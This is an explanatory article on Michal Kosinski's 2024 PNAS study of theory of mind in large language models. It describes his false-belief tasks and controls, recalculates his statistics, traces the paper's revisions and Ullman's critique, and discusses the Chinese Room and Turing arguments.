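# Michal Kosinski's 2024 PNAS paper on theory of mind in large language models

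## What the paper tested and what it found

*Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, by the psychologist Michal Kosinski, appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in October 2024. Kosinski tested eleven large language models (neural networks trained to predict the next word of a text, or LLMs) on 40 tasks built around stories in which a character believes something false. The June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 did best, solving 75% of the tasks, which Kosinski says matches the performance of six-year-old children. The older models, which date back to 2018, solved none.

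Psychologists use stories like these to test for theory of mind (ToM), the ability to track what others believe, know, want or intend, even though nobody can observe these states directly. Many of them conclude that a child who passes has ToM. OpenAI did not design GPT-4 to have ToM, but Kosinski raises the possibility in his abstract that something like it "may have emerged as an unintended by-product" of better language skills. He first suggested this in a preprint (Kosinski, 2023) that reported higher scores on an earlier version of the test. Discover Magazine's *Have AI Language Models Achieved Theory of Mind?* called the claim "stunning".

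Kosinski works at the Stanford Graduate School of Business. In its profile of him, the school highlights his earlier finding that facial recognition software could predict people's political leaning and sexual orientation. He turned to language models when the first ones became public, wondering whether they would develop humanlike capabilities.

### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the phrase "theory of mind" in a 1978 article that asked whether chimpanzees have one. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, primatologists concluded that they do not and set the question aside for a while, but the article led child psychologists to ask when children acquire the ability.

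Theory of mind is difficult to test because most everyday beliefs are true. A child who knows that the chocolate is in the cupboard can predict where its owner will look without considering what the owner believes. The facts and the belief lead to different predictions only when the owner is mistaken. Wellman, Cross and Watson explain in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (2001) that this is why false belief became the central test of whether a child distinguishes beliefs from reality.

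Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the classic version of the false-belief task in 1983. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard, and while he is out playing, his mother moves it to a drawer. The child being tested must say where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. Kosinski calls this design the unexpected transfer task. In 1987 Perner, Susan Leekam and Wimmer added the unexpected contents task, which uses a familiar container with the wrong thing inside, such as a Smarties box without Smarties. The child learns what is in the box and then must say what someone who has never looked inside will think it contains.

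Three-year-olds tend to answer that Maxi will look in the drawer, where the chocolate really is, rather than guessing at random. Wellman and colleagues pooled 178 studies and found that children answered wrongly more than 80% of the time at 30 months, were right half the time at 44 months, and did reliably better than chance from about four years. The two designs were equally hard for children.

A wrong answer can also come from forgetting the story, so experimenters usually add memory checks. In *Procedural Metacognition and False Belief Understanding in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children*, for instance, a child got credit on the transfer task only after correctly naming the object's original and current locations. Kosinski included a similar check in every story.

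### One task in full: the bag of popcorn

The models' training text probably contained the Maxi and Smarties stories many times. To avoid testing the models' memory of those stories, Kosinski used 40 new ones, 20 of each type, in the February 2024 manuscript of *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the original scenarios in August 2021, and the models' training data predates September 2021.

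In contents task 19, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, finds it and reads the label without looking inside. The story uses "popcorn" and "chocolate" equally often, so a model cannot get the answer by picking the more frequent word.

Kosinski gave each model the story followed by the start of another sentence and let the model complete it, because free answers to questions vary too much in form to grade by the thousand. The first prompt tests comprehension. Sam opens the bag and looks inside, and the correct completion of "She can clearly see that it is full of" is "popcorn". The second prompt tests whether the model can predict Sam's belief. Sam calls a friend to report that "she has just found a bag full of", and the correct completion is "chocolate". Kosinski reset the model after every completion so that it could not draw on its earlier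 answers.

The manuscript gives two kinds of result for each prompt. One is the model's continuation at temperature 0, which makes the output as repeatable as possible. The other is a set of percentages, which Kosinski obtained by generating 1,000 continuations at temperature 1 and counting the key words. On the popcorn story, GPT-4 continued the first prompt with "popcorn" and the second with "chocolate" in all 1,000 runs. Its longer continuation of the first prompt also described Sam as surprised that the label didn't match the contents, although nothing in that prompt called for a remark about her expectations.

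A model could produce these two words without tracking what the character believes, for example if it tended to put "chocolate" into phone calls to friends. Kosinski therefore ran a reversed scenario, with chocolate in the bag and "popcorn" on the label, which swaps the right answers.

He also wrote three true-belief controls, versions of the same story with a small change that makes Sam's belief correct:

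- In the open-container control, Sam looks into the bag before she reads the label.
- In the correct-label control, the label reads "popcorn", and Sam still does not look inside.
- In the informed-protagonist control, the bag stays mislabelled and closed, but a cousin calls to tell Sam that it holds popcorn and that she should ignore the label. Sam believes her.

In all three the right answer to the second prompt changes from "chocolate" to "popcorn". GPT-4's percentages for the right word were as follows.

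| Scenario | Contents prompt | Belief prompt |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | popcorn, 100% | chocolate, 100% |
| False belief, reversed | chocolate, 99.7% | popcorn, 100% |
| Open container | popcorn, 100% | popcorn, 88.5% |
| Correct label | popcorn, 99.7% | popcorn, 99.7% |
| Informed protagonist | popcorn, 100% | popcorn, 99.6% |

The weakest result is on the open-container control, where Sam has just seen the popcorn but tells her friend about a bag of chocolate in 11.5% of the continuations. This item still counts as solved because the temperature-0 continuation was "popcorn". The test would be somewhat harder to pass if answers were drawn at temperature 1. If the ten percentages in the table are independent, all ten answers would be correct in about 87% of attempts. Each control also has a reversed version, which brings the task to eight scenarios.

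### The transfer tasks

Transfer task 19 follows the Maxi story closely. John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves for work. John then comes home and wants to play with the cat. GPT-4 completed the comprehension prompt, "The cat jumps out of the", with "box" every time. For the belief prompt, "John will look for the cat in the", 99.4% of its continuations began with "basket".

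Each control again removes one condition needed for the false belief. In the present-protagonist control, John is in the room when Mark moves the cat. In the informed-protagonist control, Mark phones John afterwards and tells him about the move. In the no-transfer control, Mark takes the cat out while John is away, plays with it and puts it back in the same basket. GPT-4 gave the right word in 100% of continuations on both prompts in all three controls. It also passed the reversed false-belief story, in which the cat starts in the box.

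### Scoring, and the shortcuts it blocks

Every task has eight scenarios: one false-belief story, three true-belief controls and the reversed versions of all four. Each scenario comes with two prompts, so the 40 tasks contain 640 prompts. A model solves a task only if it answers all 16 prompts correctly, including those for the controls.

A model is very unlikely to solve a task under this rule by guessing. If it picked at random between the two key words, it would solve a task once in 2^16, or 65,536, attempts. That figure slightly overstates the test's difficulty, since the comprehension prompts are easy and a weak model may get all eight right. But a model that answered those eight correctly and guessed on the belief prompts would still solve only one task in 256, and would probably finish the battery without solving any.

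The more serious worry is that a model could reach the right answer by a shortcut, without tracking the character's belief. Several simple shortcuts fail. Assuming the character is always wrong works in the false-belief story but fails in every control. Repeating the label works in the false-belief and correct-label stories, but not once Sam has looked in the bag or heard from her cousin. Naming what is really in the bag, which amounts to the three-year-old's error, passes the controls but fails the false-belief story. Always choosing the same word fails when the label and contents are swapped.

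Research on children suggests a subtler candidate. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, discuss the puzzling finding that children who have just mastered false-belief tasks begin to fail true-belief ones. One explanation is that four-year-olds do not yet reason about beliefs and instead rely on a rule of thumb that people who have seen something know it and act successfully, while people who have not seen it act unsuccessfully. The rival explanation is that these children do understand belief but are confused by being asked such an obvious question. The rule of thumb gives the right answer in both classic tasks. It gives the wrong answer in Kosinski's correct-label control, where Sam has not looked inside but is still right about the contents, and in his no-transfer control, where John has missed everything Mark did but will still find the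 cat where he left it.

A more elaborate rule could solve the contents tasks. A model would answer all eight popcorn scenarios correctly if it gave the real contents whenever Sam had looked or been told, and the label otherwise. But this rule is close to a description of what Sam believes, and the model would need a different version for the tasks about cats and baskets.

A program graded most continuations by comparing the first word with the answer key, and Kosinski's team reviewed the irregular responses by hand. They accepted about 1% of them, such as "bullets" where the key had "ammunition". Vague continuations counted as errors even when they were not clearly wrong, such as "valuable evidence" for what a detective believes a container holds. Kosinski expects that follow-up prompts would have raised the scores somewhat.

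### Following the belief sentence by sentence

Kosinski gave GPT-4 the popcorn story one sentence at a time, testing both prompts after each addition, to see which part of the story produced the right answer. He could do this because a language model, unlike a child, can be reset after each test.

Given only the instruction to complete a story, GPT-4 tended to fill the bag with valuables. Sam told her friend about a bag of money in 79.5% of continuations and about gold in 12.9%. After the story's first sentence, which puts popcorn in the bag, GPT-4 answered "popcorn" 100% of the time for the contents and 98.8% of the time for Sam's belief. Nothing at that point suggests that Sam is mistaken. The contents answer stayed at popcorn to the end, but the belief answer began to shift towards chocolate when the story introduced the false label, and settled there once it was clear that Sam does not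 look inside. The reversed story produced nearly the same pattern, with "popcorn" and "chocolate" swapped.

The cat story produced a similar result. Before the story mentioned where the cat was, GPT-4 had John looking in the box in 61% of continuations and in the basket in 31%. After John put the cat in the basket, close to 100% of continuations placed the cat there and had John looking there. After Mark moved the cat, GPT-4 placed it in the box but still had John looking in the basket.

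These curves show GPT-4's answers changing at the sentences that should change them, which counts against the idea that a stray word near the end of the story triggers the response. But they cover only one model and two stories, both of which GPT-4 handled well, so they give no information about the ten tasks it failed.

### The scores of the eleven models

Kosinski tested GPT-1, GPT-2, six models of the GPT-3 family, ChatGPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and BLOOM, an openly available counterpart to GPT-3. All date from between June 2018 and June 2023. The older models and the smaller ones, which had up to 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), failed at least one scenario in every task. The table lists the models that solved at least one task. Its last column contains a recalculation, explained below.

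| Model | Version from | Tasks solved | 95% interval in the manuscript | 95% interval for 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci-002 | January 2022 | 5% (2 of 40) | 0–10% | 0–12% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | November 2022 | 20% (8 of 40) | 11–29% | 8–32% |
| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo | March 2023 | 20% (8 of 40) | 11–29% | 8–32% |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 75% (30 of 40) | 66–84% | 62–88% |

Model size alone does not explain the improvement. The two davinci models in the table both have 175 billion parameters, but the later one solved four times as many tasks. GPT-4's size is unknown.

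GPT-4 solved 90% of the contents tasks and 60% of the transfer tasks. Kosinski reports this gap as statistically significant (χ² = 8.07, p = .01). If the gap is real, GPT-4 differs from children, for whom Wellman and colleagues found no difference in performance between the two designs.

However, the confidence intervals behind the gap are too narrow for a test of 40 tasks. A 95% interval shows how far a score might plausibly move with a different sample of tasks, and it narrows as the number of tasks grows. The usual formula for a proportion p from n observations is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 62% to 88% for p = 0.75 and n = 40. The manuscript's interval of 66% to 84% requires n = 80, as do its other intervals.

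The reported chi-square value also matches a sample of 80. Comparing 36 successes out of 40 with 24 out of 40, using Yates's correction for small samples, gives exactly 8.07. But the battery has only 20 tasks of each type, so the comparison should be 18 out of 20 against 12 out of 20. The corrected value then falls to 3.33 (p = .07), which misses the conventional 5% threshold. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives p = .06. The uncorrected chi-square would still be significant at p = .03, so the gap is borderline and may well be real. The 80 may come from counting the original and reversed halves of each task as separate observations, which would be inappropriate here because a task is solved only when both halves are right.

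None of this threatens the main result. GPT-4 solved 30 of the 40 tasks and the next best models each solved 8, which is still a very large difference (corrected χ² = 22.1, p < .001). But the 75% figure is less precise, which makes fine comparisons between GPT-4 and other groups less reliable.

Kosinski also reports that the models' scores on the two task types correlate almost perfectly (R = .98), and he suggests that a single ability, such as detecting false beliefs, explains both sets of scores. The correlation is weak evidence for this because it rests on eleven models. Most scored at or near zero on both types and one scored far above the rest, which almost automatically produces a high correlation. Any general improvement in following a story would also produce one.

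### The comparison with six-year-olds

Kosinski bases his comparison with children on the meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues, but does not explain how he derived particular ages from it. The basic curve in that meta-analysis does not obviously lead to age six. On that curve, children answer 74.6% of false-belief questions correctly at 56 months (four years and eight months). The odds of a correct answer rise 2.94-fold with each year of age, so extending the curve to a sixth birthday gives more than 90%.

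GPT-4 was scored more strictly than the children, so its result doesn't show that it performed like a child of four and a half. The children's figure is the percentage of individual questions they answered correctly. These questions usually had two options, so a child who guessed would score 50%. GPT-4's figure is the percentage of tasks in which it answered all 16 prompts correctly, and guessing would earn a score of zero. Since GPT-4 did this in three quarters of the tasks and presumably answered many of the prompts in the others correctly, its accuracy per question must have been higher than 75%.

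The true-belief controls make the two scales even harder to compare. The children in the meta-analysis were scored on false-belief questions, and the pattern that Schidelko and Rakoczy describe suggests that many who pass those would fail controls like Kosinski's. It is unknown how many six-year-olds would get all 16 answers right on the popcorn story, and Kosinski's study did not test any children. The age label is a way of saying that GPT-4 did well on a test that young children find hard, but little evidence supports it as a measure of GPT-4's developmental level.

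## How the paper changed between the preprint and publication

Kosinski posted seven versions of the paper online between 4 February 2023 and 4 November 2024, the last six days after PNAS published it. The first was titled *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, and its best-performing model was davinci-003, the November 2022 version of GPT-3. By November 2023, "May" in the title had become "Might", the test was much harder, and GPT-4 performed best. Kosinski gave the paper its current, neutral title in February 2024.

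### The February 2023 preprint

The preprint already had 20 contents tasks and 20 transfer tasks. Each task consisted of a false-belief story and its reversed version, with three prompts each, and a model had to get all six answers right. For the popcorn story, the first prompt was the same comprehension prompt as in the final test, and the second began "She believes that the bag is full of". Kosinski worried that mentioning a belief might hint that it was wrong, so he added a third prompt that tested the belief indirectly, saying that Sam is delighted to have found the bag and then continuing "She loves eating".

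Davinci-003 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99% on the second prompt and 82% on the third. It solved all 20 transfer tasks and 17 of the 20 contents tasks, or 92.5% overall. Kosinski rounded this to 93% in the abstract and 92% in the discussion, and equated it with the performance of nine-year-old children. Davinci-002, from January 2022, solved 70%, which he put at the level of seven-year-olds. The first davinci model and BLOOM solved about 30%.

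This battery had no true-belief controls, so a model that assumed every character was mistaken would have solved every task. Kosinski did test some true beliefs when he fed davinci-003 his two example stories sentence by sentence. In an extended cat story, Mark moved the cat while John was watching, and the probability that John would look in the basket dropped from 80% to 10%. The model also switched back to "popcorn" once Sam had opened the bag. These results were evidence against the model simply assuming that characters were mistaken, but only for two of the 40 tasks.

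Kosinski also checked whether davinci-003 was responding only to how often each word occurred. He shuffled the words of each example story into 10,000 random orders and added the intact prompts. The model gave the right pattern of answers for 3% of the shuffled popcorn stories and 11% of the shuffled cat stories, while picking between the two key words at random would have produced 12.5%. Word counts therefore do not explain its success. But shuffling destroys every phrase and sentence, so this check could not detect a shortcut that depends on them, such as repeating whatever is on the label.

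The claim spread quickly, and Discover Magazine's headline, *AI Chatbot Spontaneously Develops A Theory of Mind*, dropped the "may" in Kosinski's title. Researchers were more guarded. Complexity researcher Melanie Mitchell, quoted in HOLO's *Do Large Language Models Display Emergent Theory of Mind?*, said earlier work had already shown that language models can keep track of variables and attributes in simple stories, and that calling this theory of mind was "vast over-interpretation". Alison Gopnik, who studies children's cognitive development at Berkeley, told the New York Times that the claim needed more "careful and rigorous" testing, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

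### Ullman's altered stories

The Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman tested the claim within two weeks. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), he changed the popcorn and cat stories in four ways each. Each change made the original correct answer wrong. For example, if Sam cannot read, a "chocolate" label gives her no reason to expect chocolate.

The table gives the probability that davinci-003 assigned to the wrong word on the two belief prompts. Its last column shows which of Kosinski's later controls, if any, tests the same thing.

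| Change to the story | "Believes" or "thinks" prompt | "Loves eating" or "will look" prompt | Matching control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% | None |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% | None |
| A trusted friend has told Sam what is in the bag | 97% | 81% | Informed protagonist |
| Sam filled and labelled the bag herself | 87% | 63% | None |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% | None |
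| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 74% | None |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% | 94% | Informed protagonist |
| The prompts ask about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% | None |

Davinci-003 favoured the wrong word on 15 of the 16 prompts. The exception was the second prompt about the transparent bag, where it preferred "popcorn" by 58% to 36%. Ullman first reported a failure there too, but corrected this when he found a double space before "Sam finds the bag" in his text. The model had answered "chocolate" with the extra space, so its correct answer without it is weak evidence of robust reasoning.

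Some of the cat stories are more ambiguous than the bag stories. In the one with the phone call, Ullman kept the original closing sentence, which says that John does not know what happened while he was away. That is hard to reconcile with a call announcing the move, and a careful reader might hesitate. The story in which Sam filled and labelled the bag herself does not have this ambiguity.

Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. If a machine answered 100 questions like 5 × 5 correctly but could not solve 213 × 261, we would not say it had mastered 99% of multiplication, because the failure suggests that it memorised the easy answers and never learned the method. He also recommends starting with a strong presumption that a language model lacks theory of mind, since people readily see minds where there are none.

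Ullman rejects Kosinski's argument in the preprint that if models can solve these tasks without theory of mind, psychologists must ask whether people can too, which would undermine decades of research. He replies that a test can be valid for children and still be misleading for machines, because people judge minds by what they know of the process behind the behaviour as well as by the behaviour itself. For example, a recorded voice that wishes a visitor a nice day does not deserve the reply a person would. Children also learn from orders of magnitude less language than an LLM does, so memorised patterns are less likely to explain their success. Ullman returned to what such tests measure in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), written with Hu and Sosa.

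### Kosinski's reply

In the February 2024 manuscript, Kosinski responded to Ullman by arguing that results from two out of 40 tasks are anecdotal and that failures cannot prove that a model lacks an ability. He also suggested that a model may simply not understand what transparency means.

The complaint about anecdotes was fair in 2023, since eight variants of two stories give little idea of how often a model would fail, but later tests have largely answered it. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment that used transparent containers in more of Kosinski's contents stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each chose the right word only 18.8% of the time, while guessing between the two possible words would have scored 50%. Pi and colleagues repeated the test on a later GPT-3.5 model and the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and both scored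 between 20% and 22%.

Kosinski is right that failing a task does not prove an ability is absent. A child can fail a false-belief task through inattention, and a model can fail one for reasons unrelated to belief. But Ullman only needed to show that the original successes had another plausible explanation, and a model that repeats the label even when Sam cannot read it supports one. Failures also matter under Kosinski's own final scoring rule, because one wrong answer out of 16 cancels the other 15.

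Pi and colleagues directly tested the suggestion about transparency by adding one missing step at a time to the story, and GPT-4's accuracy changed.

| Wording of the story | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 90% |

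Explaining the word did not help, which makes a vocabulary problem unlikely. GPT-4 seems not to have inferred that someone looking at a transparent container would recognise its contents. Two control sentences of the same kind helped much less. Accuracy was 27% when Anna recognised what the label said and 56% when she "visualizes" the contents, so the extra length and the mention of a mental state explain only part of the gain. Pi and colleagues conclude that the models do more than match patterns but fall short of a robust human ability, since working out what someone knows from what they can see is arguably part of theory of mind.

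This evidence is limited because, as Pi and colleagues point out, people also did relatively poorly on the transparent-container story when Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tried it in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. A label that contradicts what everyone can see is odd, and some readers may assume the author meant it to matter. Still, only two of Ullman's eight stories involve transparency, and Kosinski's explanation does not cover the unread label or the question about Mark.

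The new controls address part of the criticism. The informed-protagonist control closely resembles Ullman's two stories about trusted testimony, and GPT-4 passed it on both the popcorn and the cat tasks. The open-container control is the closest match for the transparent bag, but in that story Sam explicitly looks inside, so the model does not have to infer that she can see the popcorn. The final battery does not test the other alterations.

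### The corrected test and its scores

On 14 March 2023 Kosinski added GPT-4, which solved 95% of the original tasks, compared with 90% for davinci-003. The change log in the February 2024 manuscript has no entry for this revision. Kosinski revised the paper again in August and November 2023. By November the abstract described the three true-belief controls and gave GPT-4's score as 75%. He had also corrected the original stories, as reviewers had recommended.

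| Version of the test | Correct answers needed per task | davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stories, no controls | 6 | 90% | 95% |
| Corrected stories, no controls | 4 | 60% | At least 75% |
| Corrected stories with controls | 16 | 20% | 75% |

GPT-4's middle score must be at least 75%, because leaving out the controls can only make a task easier. The comparison also involves two versions of GPT-4, from March and June 2023.

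Davinci-003 solved 24 of the 40 corrected tasks on the false-belief stories alone. This was 30 percentage points below its score on the original stories, even though the corrected test required fewer answers per task. Something in the original stories had probably made them easier. In 16 of those 24 tasks, it gave at least one wrong answer on a control, which lowered its score by another 40 points.

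Davinci-003 did not always assume that characters were mistaken, since it would then have solved no tasks. The controls contain six belief prompts per task. If the model made errors only on those prompts, and made them independently, an accuracy of about 83% on each would produce the fall from 24 tasks to 8. Davinci-003 evidently picked up some of the differences between true and false beliefs, but not reliably enough to support the claim in the preprint. GPT-4's score fell much less, which shows that its success depended far less on the weaknesses of the first test.

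The ages attached to the scores cannot be used to measure these changes, because Kosinski also switched his source for children's performance. In February 2023 he used a 2012 study by Peterson, Wellman and Slaughter, in which five-year-olds scored 43%. In March he replaced it with the meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues, in which children reach 50% before the age of four. Davinci-003's score fell only from 93% to 90% between the two versions, but its "age" fell from nine to seven. GPT-4's later "age" of six therefore does not mean that it was three years behind davinci-003 in the February version.

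*A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) still cites Kosinski for the preprint's finding that davinci-003 achieves 93% accuracy, like a nine-year-old, although the PNAS article no longer uses the test that produced this figure. Criticism of the preprint can also be mistaken for criticism of the article. A replication atlas from FORRT, an open-science organisation, lists Ullman's paper as a failed replication of Kosinski under the title of the PNAS article. Ullman altered two stories from the preprint and tested a model that also does badly in the PNAS article, so his results do not contradict the published score for GPT-4.

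### From "spontaneously emerged" to "unintended by-product"

Kosinski softened his language unevenly. He was already cautious in the first abstract, writing that a "ToM-like ability" "may have spontaneously emerged". But he made a stronger claim in the introduction to the same preprint, suggesting that recent models "possess the ability to impute unobservable mental states to others, or ToM". In November 2023 he changed "may" to "might" in the title but dropped "-like" from the abstract, so its claim became that theory of mind itself may have emerged.

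By February 2024, the title made no claim about emergence, but the abstract still did. Kosinski returned to "ToM-like ability" and replaced spontaneous emergence with "an unintended by-product" only in the PNAS abstract. In the version he posted online six days later, he again wrote that theory of mind "may have spontaneously emerged".

The discussion changed more than the abstract. In the preprint, Kosinski offered two explanations for the models' performance, unknown language patterns or an emerging ToM-like ability, and said the second would "herald a watershed moment in AI's development". By February 2024, he had added a long philosophical argument about when a network should be credited with mental capacities. He wrote of models that "display hints of ToM" and left readers to decide whether current ones had reached that point. He was less reserved after publication, telling PsyPost in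 a 2025 interview that LLMs are "in essence, models of the human mind".

According to the change log, the conclusions "remain the same" despite the new tests. The general trend did remain, since newer models still do better than older ones and the best still solves most of the tasks. But Kosinski's original claim was based on davinci-003, the best model he had in February 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, and that claim does not hold under the final battery, where davinci-003 solves only 8 of the 40 tasks.

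## Kosinski's case for taking the results as theory of mind

GPT-4 got most of the answers right, but that alone is not a reason to credit it with theory of mind. To support that conclusion, Kosinski explains why language training might produce the ability, tries to rule out other explanations of the scores, and answers the philosophical objection that a machine could only imitate it. He also argues that a good imitation matters just as much for practical purposes.

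### Why predicting words might produce the ability

The texts that LLMs learn to predict are full of characters who believe, want and misunderstand things. Kosinski gives the example "Virginie believes that Floriane thinks that Akasha is happy." Floriane may be wrong about Akasha, and Virginie may be wrong about what Floriane thinks. A model that distinguished each character's beliefs from the facts would predict the rest of the story better than one that confused them. Training would therefore favour ToM even though nobody had set it as a goal.

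Kosinski mentions other networks that have acquired abilities in this unplanned way, such as image-processing networks that learned to count and became subject to optical illusions, and LLMs that picked up arithmetic and translation. He also cites research showing that ToM and language ability correlate strongly in humans, and that people who had very little exposure to language acquire ToM late. People who take part in family discussions and know more words for mental states also tend to do better at ToM. He concludes that ToM probably emerged as a by-product of language in humans too.

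The idea predates the preprint. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*, a 2022 review, reports the argument that a model as good as humans at predicting text would need advanced implicit ToM, because it is hard to imagine how else it could do so well. That argument concerns a model that matches human performance, and a weaker model can also reduce its errors by learning simpler regularities, such as that people in stories usually look for things where they left them. Training reinforces those too. The hypothesis gives a reason to look for ToM in LLMs, but it does not show that any particular model has learned it.

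### Three explanations of the scores

Kosinski considers three ways a model could have reached the right answers: by using memorized stories similar to the test, by luck or a shortcut in the wording, or by tracking what the characters believed.

Kosinski admits that the models were trained on stories somewhat like his. His hypothesis requires this, since he expects ToM to develop from such training, much as children seem to develop it through stories and contact with people who see things differently. A model might merely repeat an ending from its training data, but he argues that even a model that had memorized similar tasks would need "a ToM-like ability" to adapt the old answers to the controls and reversed scenarios.

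That conclusion is too strong. A model can adapt its answer to a reversed scenario by swapping two words, and a rule about who has looked and who has been told would be enough to pass the popcorn controls. The controls show that GPT-4 was doing something more flexible than recall, but they don't establish what it was doing.

The 16-answer rule makes luck a negligible explanation, and the controls rule out the simplest shortcuts. Kosinski still acknowledges that memory and shortcuts "likely apply to some of the answers", so he claims only that GPT-4 may have solved some of the tasks by tracking beliefs.

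He finds further signs of tracking in GPT-4's unprompted remarks. After completing the sentence about where the cat jumps out, it said that this surprised John, who had expected the cat to be in the basket. Kosinski also cites the sentence-by-sentence tests, in which the predicted belief changed at the right moments. However, he reports similar results of both kinds for davinci-003, which failed 32 of the 40 tasks in the final battery. A model can evidently show these signs on some stories without having a reliable ability.

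Ruling out rival explanations supports the remaining one only if the list of rivals is complete. In a 2025 letter to PNAS, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues accept that the controls exclude simple rules but want researchers to examine other alternatives, such as associative learning. They recommend building a case from several kinds of evidence, as researchers who study animals and children do.

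Kosinski also offers as evidence the .98 correlation between the two task types, but the models in the middle have limited influence on that figure because so many models scored zero and GPT-4 scored far above the rest. If davinci-003's eight solved tasks had all been contents tasks and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo's eight had all been transfer tasks, that would be striking evidence for two separate abilities, yet the correlation would still be about .7.

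The correlation also doesn't show whether ToM is distinct from general capability. Psychologists have independent reasons to treat ToM in humans as a distinct ability. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that it emerges early, is specific to agents and can vary separately from general intelligence, and suggests that claims about LLMs may need similar support. For example, it would be useful to find two models with equal general capability but very different scores on false-belief tasks.

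### From the Chinese Room to a brain made of rooms

Even if GPT-4 tracks beliefs in some sense, a critic can object that a computer only imitates understanding. The philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument for this in 1980. As *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes it, Searle imagines himself in a room, receiving Chinese characters that he cannot read. He uses a detailed manual in English to work out which characters to send back. People outside may think he understands Chinese, but he is only following instructions. Searle concludes that a computer running a program also follows instructions without understanding.

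Kosinski agrees that nobody in this scenario understands Chinese, and he does not adopt the common reply to Searle that the man and the manual together form a system that does. He argues instead that the room is a misleading picture of a neural network. He compares the man to a single neuron, which processes its input according to a set of instructions and passes on the result. A Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese even though none of its neurons do.

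He develops this reply in a thought experiment:

1. Take the brain of a native Chinese speaker and replace every neuron with a tiny Chinese Room. The operator in each room follows instructions that reproduce everything the original neuron did, down to the release of neurotransmitters.
2. Credit this replica with the abilities of the original brain, including ToM, although none of the operators knows any Chinese. Kosinski follows the futurists Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec here.
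3. Now start again with a single room. Add more rooms, arrange them in layers like those of an LLM, and train the network to predict the next word in Chinese texts. The operators begin with random instructions and refine them using feedback. Eventually the network writes like a person and solves false-belief tasks.
4. Keep expanding and rearranging the network until it becomes the replica brain from the first step.

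Kosinski argues that because the single room has no ToM and the finished replica does, ToM must emerge at some point between the two. He adds that a brain does not lose its mental abilities the moment it loses some neurons, as ageing shows, so ToM should not require the complete replica. He then asks whether ToM appears before, alongside or after the ability to solve the tasks, and whether current LLMs have reached that point. "We leave it to the reader to answer this question," he writes.

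The argument does answer the common objection that an LLM only multiplies numbers. If a network of mindless parts can have ToM, then multiplying numbers does not by itself rule it out. Shevlin (2026) similarly concludes in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* that a mechanistic account, such as the claim that LLMs "just" predict text, does not automatically make a psychological account of the same behaviour redundant.

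But the thought experiment cannot show where ToM begins. A network might solve the tasks in the third step using elaborate rules and acquire ToM only when it is rearranged in the fourth. That rearrangement could matter, because an LLM is not simply a smaller brain. ToM might also develop gradually, with no single starting point. Kosinski's results do rule out size alone as a sign of ToM, since BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, solved none of the tasks.

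Some philosophers would also reject the second step. Closer To Truth reports that Searle thought an artificial machine might one day be conscious, but denied that even a perfectly detailed simulation of brain states would be enough. In his 1980 article, he imagined a man operating water pipes arranged like the connections in a Chinese speaker's brain, and argued that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

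Kosinski describes his reasoning as "akin to Block's Chinese Nation argument". The scenarios are similar, but the conclusions differ. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the people of China communicating by radio, each doing the job of one neuron, so that together they controlled an artificial body. He meant this as an objection to functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, regardless of what it is made of. *Does neural computation feel like something?* notes that the computational version of this view also covers consciousness. If functionalism were right, the nation as a whole would have a mind, which Block thought implausible. Kosinski accepts this kind of conclusion for his replica.

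How much these objections matter depends on what Kosinski means by ToM. He invites them by listing consciousness alongside ToM among the replica's properties. But Shevlin distinguishes "deep" mental concepts, which depend on how a system works inside, from "shallow" ones such as belief and desire, which depend on this much less. If ToM is simply the ability to track what others believe, want or know, it seems closer to the shallow kind. A replica that tracked beliefs as well as a person would then have ToM whether or not it was conscious, and Kosinski would hardly need the thought experiment. He would still need evidence that GPT-4 tracks beliefs rather than relying on something simpler.

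*When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) says Kosinski's comparison of artificial neurons to Chinese rooms makes sense mechanically, but suggests that debating whether models are merely such rooms may be unproductive. Kosinski makes a practical argument that avoids this debate.

### Turing's practical argument

In 1950 the computing pioneer Alan Turing pointed out that people do not demand proof that others think, but follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Kosinski draws on this to argue that the difference between having theory of mind and behaving as if one had it is largely meaningless in practice. A machine that can anticipate what people believe will be better at giving advice and settling conflicts, but also at deceit, manipulation and psychological abuse. People are likely to see it as more human, which could affect its role in society and its legal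 status.

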